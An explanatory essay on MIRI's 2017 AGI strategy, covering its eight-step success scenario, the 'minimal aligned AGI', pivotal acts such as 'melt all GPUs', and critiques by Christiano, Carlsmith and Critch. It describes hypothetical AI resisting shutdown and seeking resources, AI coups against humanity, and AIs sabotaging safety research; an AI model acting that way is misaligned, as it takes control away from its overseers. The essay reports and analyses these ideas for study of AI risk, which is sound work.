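# MIRI's 2017 strategy: a minimal aligned AGI built by a project with time to spend on safety

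## Who was MIRI, and what did it believe about AI in 2017?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. In 2017 its staff described the plan they thought gave humanity the best chance of surviving the arrival of such systems. A careful developer, well ahead of its rivals, would build a general-purpose AI with only the abilities needed for a few tasks. It would then use that AI to end the period in which anyone could destroy the world with general-purpose AI. MIRI has since abandoned the plan and now calls for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

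### From speeding AI up to aligning it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption when he looked into how to make such a machine behave well. Around 2003 the institute turned to that problem, which it then called "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* likens his earlier plan to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head.

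From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it moved to its own mathematical research on what it means for a machine to reason and decide well, which it called "agent foundations". Standard decision theory treats the decision-maker as outside the world it acts on. But a real AI runs on a computer inside that world, has limited time to think, and may have to reason about itself or a successor it builds. MIRI's researchers looked for theories that would still work under those conditions.

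In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, the text of a talk at Google, Nate Soares (2017) explained why anyone worried about AI would start so far from engineering. He compared the state of alignment research to chess before Claude Shannon's famous paper on the subject. Since Shannon, people have known that an unlimited computer could play perfect chess by building the whole tree of possible moves and working backwards from the wins. Before him, they could not have described even that method. Soares said that he similarly could not write a smarter-than-human system that would put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, however large a computer he was given.

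Soares had been executive director since 1 June 2015, when Luke Muehlhauser left the post for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell (Muehlhauser 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*). By 2017 Soares had handed much of the daily management to the chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, to spend more time on research. Rob Bensinger, another staff member, did much of the work of explaining MIRI's views to outsiders and made several later clarifications of the 2017 strategy.

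MIRI was a small organisation, with a 2017 budget of roughly $1.9 million according to its year-end fundraising post (MIRI 2017). In April it had forecast $2.1 to $2.5 million, but more researchers left than it had expected. Its December fundraiser had a top target of $1.25 million and raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, counting matching funds that MIRI still expected to receive. MIRI hoped to hire around ten more research staff over two years. It was too small to compete with Google's DeepMind to build advanced AI and was not trying to, but it hoped to influence the people who would build it.

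### AGI, capabilities and alignment

MIRI used "general intelligence" to mean the human ability to reason, plan and do science across very different subjects. *Why AI Safety?*, an introductory page by MIRI, argues that this is one ability because humans did not evolve separate mental equipment for theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery, so a fairly small set of changes since our split from chimpanzees must account for all of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that kind of breadth. It need not be conscious, have emotions or resemble a person in any other respect. MIRI cared that it could model the real world well and find ways of changing it. Soares had in mind something like an automated scientist.

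Researchers use "capabilities" for whatever makes a system good at reaching goals, such as accurate prediction and efficient search through possible actions. Alignment concerns which goals the system has and whether it pursues them in a way its makers find acceptable. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, described the problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". An aligned AGI reliably does what its makers intend, without catastrophic side effects.

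Soares illustrated the gap between capabilities and alignment with an imaginary box that takes any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's value extremely large. He said he could see how to cause a random catastrophe with such a box, but had no idea how to do anything good with it in the real world. He therefore thought it was too early for the press to worry about the wrong people getting AGI first, because well-meaning and malicious owners would get equally bad results until somebody knew how to direct the machine toward a goal.

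Some discoveries that help with alignment also help people build AGI, so a safety researcher who publishes one may bring AGI closer before alignment is solved. MIRI's worry about this led to much of its behaviour in 2017, including its growing secrecy.

### Why an unaligned AGI would be lethal

MIRI's argument begins with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that goals and intelligence can vary independently. A machine can be very good at finding actions that score highly on any measure, and getting better at the search does not improve the measure. Soares's example was the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron. If the broom acts to maximize the probability that the cauldron is full, it will keep fetching water even when that probability reaches 99.9%, in case there is a leak. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it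 could then no longer fill the cauldron. Resources, knowledge and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek them even if nobody asked it to. This could bring it into conflict with humans, who need many of the same resources and might switch it off. MIRI expected AI to go far beyond human ability, perhaps quickly, and so to win such a conflict. It also expected that the goals people managed to give an AGI would only approximate what they wanted.

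Little of this came from observing dangerous AI systems, since none existed in 2017. Soares relied heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured brains only for passing on genes, yet humans came to value love, beauty and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control. Training an AI toward a target might likewise produce a system that pursues a different goal, one that merely coincided with the target during training. He also cited Bird and Layzell's experiment, which used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. The program left the capacitor unused and turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which replayed a signal from the test equipment. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find solutions its designers never imagined, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine would seek power. The analogy with evolution is more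 relevant, but it is a single case, and no engineer was inspecting the brains as they developed.

MIRI's tone in 2017 was grave, but much less so than it is now. Soares told an audience at Google that these claims "don't mean that we're screwed", and general-purpose AI could bring enormous benefits if researchers solved alignment. MIRI has since said that its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

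### Shorter timelines

In 2017, MIRI changed its mind about how soon AGI would come. Its introductory page had said that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 or 150 years away. In April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff had reconsidered the question and now thought early arrival more likely than before.

Part of their evidence was that AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would draw more talented people into it. Groups associated with AGI were also showing clearer signs of profit. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab, FAIR, had all made AGI their stated goal, and researchers generally seemed more willing to discuss it than a few years earlier. MIRI had already noted the trend in its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), after FAIR proposed a way to measure progress toward AGI.

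The remaining evidence was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had recently won 60 games in a row against top professionals. MIRI's researchers were struck that fairly general existing methods, with a great deal of computing power, had gone within months from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. They did not regard AlphaGo as a great conceptual advance. The methods had met surprisingly few obstacles in Go, which is hard for humans and depends heavily on recognising patterns. So MIRI lowered its estimate of how many new ideas the field would need before machines rivalled humans in other areas.

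AlphaGo is the only item on MIRI's list that is direct evidence about how hard AGI is to build. The rest show that more people were trying to build it, which matters for timing but would also be true in a boom that failed to produce AGI. MIRI itself noted that the list was far from complete.

MIRI published no percentages, so the size of the change is hard to measure. On average, its research staff gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still put medium-to-high probability on AGI not having arrived by 2035. This modest revision left room for a plan that would take a decade or more. When MIRI polled most of its researchers on AGI timelines in the autumn of 2023, the median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52.

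The revision changed what MIRI did. If AGI came early, few important new developers would have time to appear, so the existing ones mattered more. MIRI therefore put more effort into exchanging ideas with OpenAI and DeepMind, and less into reaching AI researchers in general. Early AGI would also be more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the day, so MIRI adjusted its research. It began some exploratory work that it meant to keep private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid hastening AGI.

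Outside MIRI, the secrecy was at least as noticeable as the forecast. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, covered the update in his weekly newsletter under the heading "Secret research to save us all" and summarized MIRI's view as that powerful AI "may be (slightly) closer than we think" (Clark 2017, *Import AI Newsletter 41*).

### The five texts of 2017

MIRI never published its strategy as a single document. In the April update it promised a more systematic account of how it saw the situation, covering guidelines for AGI projects, the difficulty of alignment, the need to understand how AI systems think, and ways of limiting what an AGI does. What exists is spread over five texts:

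1. **February:** Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that safety takes extra code, extra testing and slower methods, so a careful project needs longer than a reckless one.
2. **April:** *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced the shorter timelines, the private research and the closer contact with leading developers.
3. **October:** Yudkowsky, in *Minimality principle*, argued that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next ones from destroying the world.
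4. **November:** Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a memo unpublished until 2022, set out what a developer would need before anyone could trust it with the job.
5. **December:** the fundraising post of 1 December joined these ideas into a chain of eight steps, running from a good long-term future back to research that could start at once.

Of these texts, the April and December posts gave MIRI's position as an organisation, and the ideas in the April post were Soares's. Yudkowsky wrote the other three in his own voice. In February he was replying to questioners who accepted the orthogonality thesis but doubted that alignment would take much longer. He explained in the November memo that it began as an informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked what a "good project" would look like. The memo is blunter than anything MIRI published that year,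 and in it he names the companies and executives he criticises.

The memo came out on 30 May 2022. Bensinger, who posted it, said that some of the staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed to write a revision they were happy with. They published the draft nearly unchanged, with reminders throughout that it dated from 2017. He had earlier called some of the subject matter "reasonably sensitive". So for more than four years, most readers knew the strategy from the last part of an appeal for donations, which gives one sentence to the conditions that the memo explains at length.

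In a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger wrote that at least two people had mistaken the eight steps for MIRI's own plan of work. The steps were MIRI's best guess at what would have happened in the world if things turned out well, and most were for other people to take. MIRI aimed its own research at the last step, helping future developers choose kinds of AGI that they could understand and align.

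## What did the 2017 strategy say, step by step?

MIRI published its strategy on 1 December 2017 under the heading "Strategic background". MIRI started with the outcome it wanted, asked "What is the likeliest way that the outcome in question might occur?", and then asked the same question about each answer until it reached something people could start on at once. The steps therefore run in reverse chronological order, from step 1, the good future at the end, to step 8, the work that has to come first.

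### Steps 1 to 3: a good future and the time to choose it

In step 1, humanity's goal is to work out the best possible long-run future and bring it about, with good outcomes for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that people could say very little with confidence about what such a future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to permanently commit to one vision would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing it and in carrying it out.

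So humanity needs time, and step 2 is a stable period that provides it. The period begins once nobody can destroy the world with AGI, and it ends when humanity has worked out how to make its long-run future go well. AGI may exist throughout, since the strategy relies on AGI to reach the stable period. People would use the time to improve their judgment and knowledge. They might also solve what MIRI called the full alignment problem, making an AGI safe even when it acts entirely on its own.

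Step 3 is to end the acute risk period, the time during which somebody could soon destroy the world with AGI. MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to turn out catastrophically if people made them under the time pressure this danger creates. For example, a developer who feared that a rival was months from causing a disaster might tell an AGI to act on whatever account of human values was ready. MIRI wanted developers to remove the danger first and leave the question of values for the stable period afterward.

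### The stable period and the long reflection

Seven weeks later the philosopher William MacAskill described a similar idea, which he called the "long reflection", in an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*). He proposed that people first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Perhaps 10 billion people would then spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable, before anyone settles the stars or commits civilisation to one path. He considered the delay trivial because humanity may last for billions of years. He later suggested "a million years or something" (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

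Toby Ord, also a philosopher, used the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He proposed that humanity first reach "existential security", then hold the long reflection, and then achieve its potential. These phases match MIRI's steps 3, 2 and 1.

MacAskill's main reason for waiting was that people have so often been confident and wrong about morality. Aristotle, who devoted much of his life to ethics, defended slavery. MIRI shared this worry and added a technical one, that even if people knew exactly which future they wanted, they did not know how to make an autonomous AGI pursue it.

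The two ideas differ more in how much safety they require. MIRI gave no length for the stable period, and its immediate concern was to end the danger from AGI. Ord wanted a low total risk of existential catastrophe, from every source and over all future time. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of his book, includes his arithmetic. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

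The longer the stable period, the lower the risk per century has to be. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of getting through MacAskill's 10,000 years (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), but a 99.5% chance of getting through 50 years. Even a short period could allow a great deal of thought if AI or human minds running quickly on computers did much of the thinking.

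MacAskill also thought it would be reckless to tell highly capable AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted people to keep the final judgment, or to pass it to machines only gradually. MIRI left more room for eventual delegation, since it listed aligning fully autonomous AGI among the things people might achieve in the stable period.

According to *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, critics argue that the big decisions can't be postponed in this way, because removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and space settlement. The long reflection is supposed to make those same decisions. This is a serious problem for MIRI's version too, because somebody has to end the acute risk period, in a hurry, before the stable period can start. MIRI's answer was to do as little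 as possible at that stage, with a project carrying out a few technical tasks and not imposing a vision of the future. That makes the problem smaller, but whoever can stop everyone else from causing a catastrophe with AGI has already settled a good deal about who holds power.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill loosens his earlier proposal by treating the long reflection as only one form of a broader goal, a society on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is.

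### Steps 4 to 6: how the danger ends

In step 4, MIRI expected that people would need some new technology to end the acute risk period. It thought several plausible technologies could do this but named none. Elsewhere, MIRI writers call a decisive use of such a technology a "pivotal act". Step 4 is the least supported step because MIRI did not explain in the post why laws or treaties could not be enough without a new technology. This omission matters more in hindsight, since MIRI now asks governments for an international halt.

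In step 5, AGI helps develop the protective technology. MIRI thought this was the likeliest way to get the technology in time, because it expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the danger, including other technologies that might speed up invention in general. It claimed only that *if* anyone could use early AGI safely at all, a project could probably use it to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, and that those tasks would be enough. MIRI had no firm view on who would build the system. The builder might be a small Silicon Valley startup or a large multinational collaboration, depending on how much money and how many new ideas early AGI required.

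The system in step 5 is task-directed, meaning that it carries out human orders of limited scope. Nick Bostrom calls the alternative a "Sovereign", an AGI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Step 6 adds that the AGI should be minimal, with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard and thought that each further capability would make it substantially harder.

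In a comment on a later post by Bensinger, a reader asked whether a minimal AGI was supposed to build a task-directed AGI, which would then help build a Sovereign. The outline makes better sense if steps 5 and 6 describe a single system, with "task-directed" referring to the kind of work it does and "minimal" to how much it can do. Humanity could wait until the stable period to build a Sovereign, if it ever wanted one.

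### Steps 7 and 8: what its builders would need

MIRI then imagined that somebody had built a minimal aligned AGI and gave two factors that would explain the success.

The first, step 7a, is a technological lead held by an "operationally adequate" project, one that meets MIRI's conditions on matters such as secrecy, leadership and purpose. The project needs the lead because safety work takes time. If a less careful rival is only weeks behind, the project must either skip that work or let the rival finish first. In 2017, MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions, though it saw various ways one might. The copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), uses the phrase "strategically adequate" to mean the same thing as "operationally adequate".

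The second factor, step 7b, is what MIRI called a strong white-boxed understanding of the system, meaning that the developers know which cognitive problem each part is solving and how the parts interact. MIRI based this requirement on secure software, which is designed so that a security expert can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen weakness. AGI developers would likewise have to account for all the advanced computation in their system, and state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that it was safe. They would also have to reject any modification that left them unable to give such an account, however much it improved performance.

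Developers cannot easily add that kind of understanding at the end, so in step 8 leading researchers have to steer the field early toward designs that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that with most approaches to AGI, developers would have to delay for several years to make a finished system safe. A project that chose a design that is hard to align could use up its whole lead this way, so the early choice of design helps determine how large a lead a project needs.

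### Two misreadings

Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's own plan of work, which was the first mistake Bensinger corrected in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. The mistake was easy to make because the list appeared in a fundraising appeal, and in its December newsletter MIRI (2017) advertised it under the label "Actual goals". For its part in step 8, MIRI studied gaps in the field's understanding of reasoning and decision-making and planned to share what it learned with leading developers.

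At least two others misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI". They thought MIRI was telling developers to do the bare minimum of safety work and then launch, or to keep the system weak instead of making it reliable. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also limit its capabilities. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should work or fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended. MIRI later added a note on this to the fundraising post.

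A commenter on *Two clarifications* asked whether a developer with one unsolved safety problem could run the system anyway, at a scale too small for the problem to appear. The reply was that a developer who has to rely heavily on such a limit is probably "in a really bad state", and that a system that never searches for dangerous solutions is far better than one that searches for them but lacks the hardware to find them.

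### What the list implies about the odds

MIRI called the eight-step chain its "mainline" success scenario, meaning that if the long-run outcome is good, this is the most plausible explanation of how it came about. MIRI gave no probability of a good outcome, so a reader can accept all eight steps without knowing how likely success was.

Somebody who agreed with MIRI about which route was likeliest to lead to a good outcome could be fairly hopeful or close to despair. Suppose that this route has a 3% chance of leading to a good outcome and all other routes together have a 1% chance. The route then accounts for three quarters of the total chance, but that total is only 4%. If the figures are 30% and 10%, the route's share is still three quarters, but the total is 40%.

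The most likely route also doesn't have to be more likely than all the others combined. If ten other routes had a 1% chance each, the 3% route would still be the most likely, but it would account for less than a quarter of good outcomes. MIRI acknowledged other routes in a footnote. It thought they were less likely, but likely enough that the world should put some resources into them.

Bensinger later had to defend the distinction between the best available chance and a good chance. In *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), he complained that some readers took "our best shot, but nowhere near on track" as advice to give up on alignment.

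One could roughly estimate the odds of reaching the goal in step 1 by multiplying the probabilities of the other conditions, of which there are eight if 7a and 7b count separately. If each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 90% each it is 43%, and at 70% it is below 6%, so small changes in the guesses change the estimate a lot.

The calculation also wrongly treats the conditions as independent. For example, AI developers might be either serious about safety or careless, with an even chance of each. If they are serious, each condition has a 98% chance of holding, and if they are careless, 62%. Each condition still has an 80% chance on average. But the chance that all eight hold rises to about 44%, because when one condition holds, the developers are more likely to be serious, which makes the other conditions more likely to hold too. Dependence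 can also lower the chance. Developers who insist on understanding every part of their system will probably work more slowly, and so may lose their lead.

Yudkowsky distrusted this whole style of estimate. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticised an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chances at 74%.

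Yudkowsky blamed three habits. People forget that success at earlier stages should change their estimates for later ones. They also overlook other ways to reach a stage, or to do without it. For example, according to the reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's last stage was a fight at the convention, which never took place because Trump won enough delegates. Finally, people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

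Several commenters thought "fallacy" was too strong, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament used the method all the time. They have a point, because multiplication gives the right answer if each figure is the chance of a condition *given* that the earlier ones have held, and one surprising election is weak evidence against the method. But the errors are easy to make with MIRI's chain. Several technologies might satisfy step 4, and in step 5 MIRI called AGI only the most likely way to get one. Multiplying the probabilities of all eight conditions gives at most the chance of success by this one route, so the total chance of a good outcome must be higher.

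### The fuller account that never came

MIRI wrote that many of these points needed more explanation and promised it "in the near future". When a reader later asked where the explanation was, Bensinger replied that a November 2018 update had covered MIRI's own plans. He said that staff had repeatedly failed to write about the wider strategy in a way they felt comfortable publishing, and that he expected no major post on it in the next six months. Yudkowsky's memo, released in 2022, explained the conditions in step 7a.

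The reader had also asked what the other routes in the footnote were and which technologies MIRI had in mind for step 4. He guessed that they included enhancing human intelligence and running copies of human brains on computers.

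## What was the first AGI supposed to do?

MIRI called the unspecified invention in step 4 a "risk-mitigating technology", but its staff usually discussed the "pivotal act", meaning what people would do with that technology. For example, if the technology were a machine that copies human brains into computers, the act could be using it to run fifty alignment researchers at high speed. In his 2017 memo, Yudkowsky wrote that the first AGI needed to perform a "minimal act that ensures nobody else will destroy the world shortly thereafter".

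### A guarded definition

Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Nobody can measure that directly, so in practice he asked whether an act would "upset the gameboard", which means greatly changing humanity's chances or the conditions that determine them. He didn't count curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis, because afterwards somebody could still destroy the world with AGI just as easily. One borderline case, in his view, was a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies.

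He also called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people should take special care not to stretch, because he expected researchers to have a motive to do so. Suppose a donor who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A paper on how driverless trucks will affect employment is much easier to finish than one on controlling a machine smarter than its makers. To win the grant, an applicant could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link might be real, but truckers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on relations between countries, so the effect on the risk of extinction would be very small. Yudkowsky feared that without a strict definition, money raised to prevent extinction would pay for research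 that universities would have done anyway.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI that wiped out humanity counted as a pivotal event. This made it confusing to ask how hard pivotal acts are, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed to reserve the term for good outcomes and to call the bad ones existential catastrophes. Many people now use "pivotal act" even more narrowly, to mean shutting down every competing AGI project.

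### Theorems, cards and uploaded researchers

Yudkowsky tested the definition on several imaginary cases. In one, an AI is so tightly confined that it can only output proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A program checks each proof and throws it away, so humans learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a system might be fairly safe, but Yudkowsky knew of no theorem that would save the world if people learned it was provable. The AI could advance mathematics, which can help with alignment, but many other things advance mathematics too. He said MIRI would make the idea a high priority if anyone found a world-saving use for it.

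A similar real case occurred in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, rather than as a paper in English. The proof was 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because Claude is a general-purpose system and everyone can read the proof, this achievement was more useful than anything the confined prover could produce. It still did nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI, which is why Yudkowsky had put this theorem on his list of non-pivotal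 events.

Yudkowsky also compared AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AIs that play chess or trade shares. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that destroys everything. Dealing continues until an ace appears or another card stops it. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal. Neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although he called that highly desirable.

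The cards show why he ignored most AI products, since removing an ordinary card leaves all the aces in the deck. Small improvements could still matter if there were enough of them. Eighty cards that each added one percentage point would raise the share of red aces from 10% to 90%, as the single pivotal card does. Yudkowsky and his critics later made it a central point of disagreement whether people can find and make that many small improvements in time.

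The last case is an act that Yudkowsky did count as pivotal. The operators have an AI that can build molecular nanotechnology (machines made with atomic precision), but they have kept it from modelling human minds in much detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them on computers. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar month, each researcher experiences about 833 years, and the group does more than 40,000 years of work. MacAskill's long reflection, which lasts 10,000 years, would take them one calendar year.

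The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but Yudkowsky counted the act as pivotal because they would no longer be racing the rest of the world on equal terms and would have almost unlimited time to check their work. One participant in the discussion of *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* said they would have been really confident in uploading fewer than ten people, but worried that anyone who ran so much faster than everyone else might go insane from loneliness. Fifty researchers would have company, but they would spend centuries cut off from the rest of humanity. It's also unclear how an AI could learn enough neuroscience to build the device while knowing so little about minds.

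### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's best-known example is to "melt all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI). An AGI would build tiny self-copying machines that spread through the open air and destroy these chips everywhere, without harming anything else. In a written conversation on 5 September 2021 about how hard alignment would be, Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that he used the phrase to indicate how powerful a pivotal act would have to be.

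He said that this was a stand-in for an easier act he had in mind. The machines would have to work all over the world, around people and in countless situations their designers could not foresee, so making them safe would take far more alignment work than necessary. He would not name the easier act because he thought every sufficiently powerful act was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider politically acceptable. The stand-in let him discuss the scale of the problem and truthfully tell anyone who was outraged that he did not plan to do it.

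He also used the example as a quick test of other people's alignment proposals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, he suggested asking how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thought many proposals failed this test because the system they described either could not do something that large or, if it could, would not be easy to align. He called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power a real pivotal act would need.

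Outsiders can't check that estimate, because Yudkowsky never described the easier act. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, he wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such acts are. He complained that Critch's alternative was too vague for anyone to tell whether it was less scary. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to his own undisclosed act.

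### Strong enough to matter, weak enough to be safe

An act that ends the acute risk period has to stop every other project from destroying the world, including those run by people who do not want to stop. But people also have to be able to do it safely with the first AGI they build. These requirements conflict because a more powerful act generally requires a more capable AGI, which is harder to align.

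The easiest solution would be an AI that is too weak to be dangerous but can still save the world. Yudkowsky called saving the world this way a "pivotal weak act", and in *AGI Ruin* he claimed that none exists. He argued first that it isn't enough for the leading developers to hold back. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expected that two years after one group could destroy the world, five others could do it too. A harmless AI that doesn't stop those groups would not save the world, just as building a sponge, in his example, would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying it six months later.

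He then argued that an AI able to stop those groups would not be harmless. The project's opponents are about as capable as the project itself. If its staff could defeat them with ideas of their own, they could do so now, without waiting for AGI. So they must be relying on the AI to work out something they could not. Yudkowsky thought the skills needed for this would carry over to dangerous tasks, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. He compared running such an AI to running a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while its design keeps working.

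Practice would not solve the problem either. An AI can learn a safe, easily repeated task by failing millions of times, but it can't learn to stop every other AGI project by failing a thousand times, because people would notice. The AI's skill and good behaviour would both have to carry over from safe exercises to a dangerous task it had never tried.

This claim is consistent with the 2017 strategy, since even the minimal aligned AGI would have been powerful enough to kill everyone. In his 2017 memo, Yudkowsky expected that the operators would barely be able to keep the first AGI from creating an unaligned superintelligence. They would have to supervise it constantly and watch every other AGI project, so the "act" could turn into a lasting system of control.

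Yudkowsky argues persuasively that a harmless tool will not defeat determined rivals by itself. His stronger claim, that no weak pivotal act exists at all, has less support. Part of his evidence is that nobody had found one, but few people had looked. He also assumed that if people could carry out a sufficient plan without advanced AI, they would not need AI for it. But people often leave workable plans undone because they disagree about the danger, do not trust one another or lack the staff. An AI no cleverer than a good human expert might help with all of these by doing a great deal of ordinary work. Yudkowsky considered one idea of this kind, having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and dismissed it because it would not stop anyone from building AGI. He was probably right about that example, but other ideas of this kind may be harder to dismiss.

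### Many small steps instead of one

In his 2017 memo, Yudkowsky had credited only one other person, Paul Christiano, with serious work on alignment as a whole. Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with much of it, including that AI systems might permanently take power from humans in an abrupt coup, and that getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI would be a difficult policy problem. But he wrote that the whole notion of a pivotal act "seems misguided".

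Christiano expected aligned AI systems to reduce the danger in many smaller ways, none of which would have to save the world by itself. They could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate what unaligned AI might do. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if well-behaved AIs already compete throughout the economy, a rogue AI will find it harder to gain much money and influence.

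In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this approach in more detail and called it a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He wanted AI systems to do alignment research, secure the world's software, watch for rogue AIs, forecast risks, and help governments negotiate and enforce limits on AI development. This work would be most valuable in what he called the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to make a radical difference but can't yet take power from humanity. Better defences would enlarge the sweet spot, because an AI would have to be more capable to overcome them.

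Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI becomes useful enough before it becomes dangerous enough. Christiano expected AI to help with alignment in small ways well before it could double the pace of AI research, and to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it could. Yudkowsky expected the really useful work to require a dangerous system. When Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can, Yudkowsky replied that this was one of the worst tasks to start with, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in tremendous detail. He preferred using it to engineer nanotechnology, which he considered less dangerous, though still lethally so.

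Christiano also rejected the argument about practice. He expected developers to train early systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine the resulting abilities in large projects, with many humans involved at first. In that case, no AI would have to go straight from harmless exercises to a world-changing task.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence for Christiano's view of the order. An AI helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century and a half, and humanity survived. In 2021, Yudkowsky granted that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, but he doubted that this had much in common with solving alignment. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Several independent programs confirmed the proof's 17 million lines within about a day, while nobody has a comparable way to confirm that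 a powerful AI is aligned. Christiano thought that checking an idea is much easier than producing it in almost every field. If alignment is an exception, AI could produce a lot of convincing but wrong research.

Carlsmith was not sure that the sweet spot exists or that developers could stay in it for long. AIs that can speed up safety research can probably speed up AI development too, so safety research has to stay ahead of development or help people slow it down. He also worried that AIs might sabotage the safety research, and that developers might lack the time or political support to do enough of it.

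Defenders of the pivotal act add that many helpful-sounding plans would leave the world in the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year, humanity's chance of surviving 50 years is about 0.5%. Many small steps that cut the yearly risk to a steady 5% would raise that chance to only about 8%. If the steps instead halved the risk every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 81%. So small steps can be enough without a pivotal act, but only if they keep reducing the danger as AI grows more capable.

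Christiano also objected that an AI developer strong enough to restrict powerful computers everywhere could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thought ordinary political influence was more likely to win such restrictions, though he admitted that success would be historically unusual. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed that humanity needed a large change of course, but objected to getting the whole change from one act by one person, institution or AI.

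### Would the act buy enough time?

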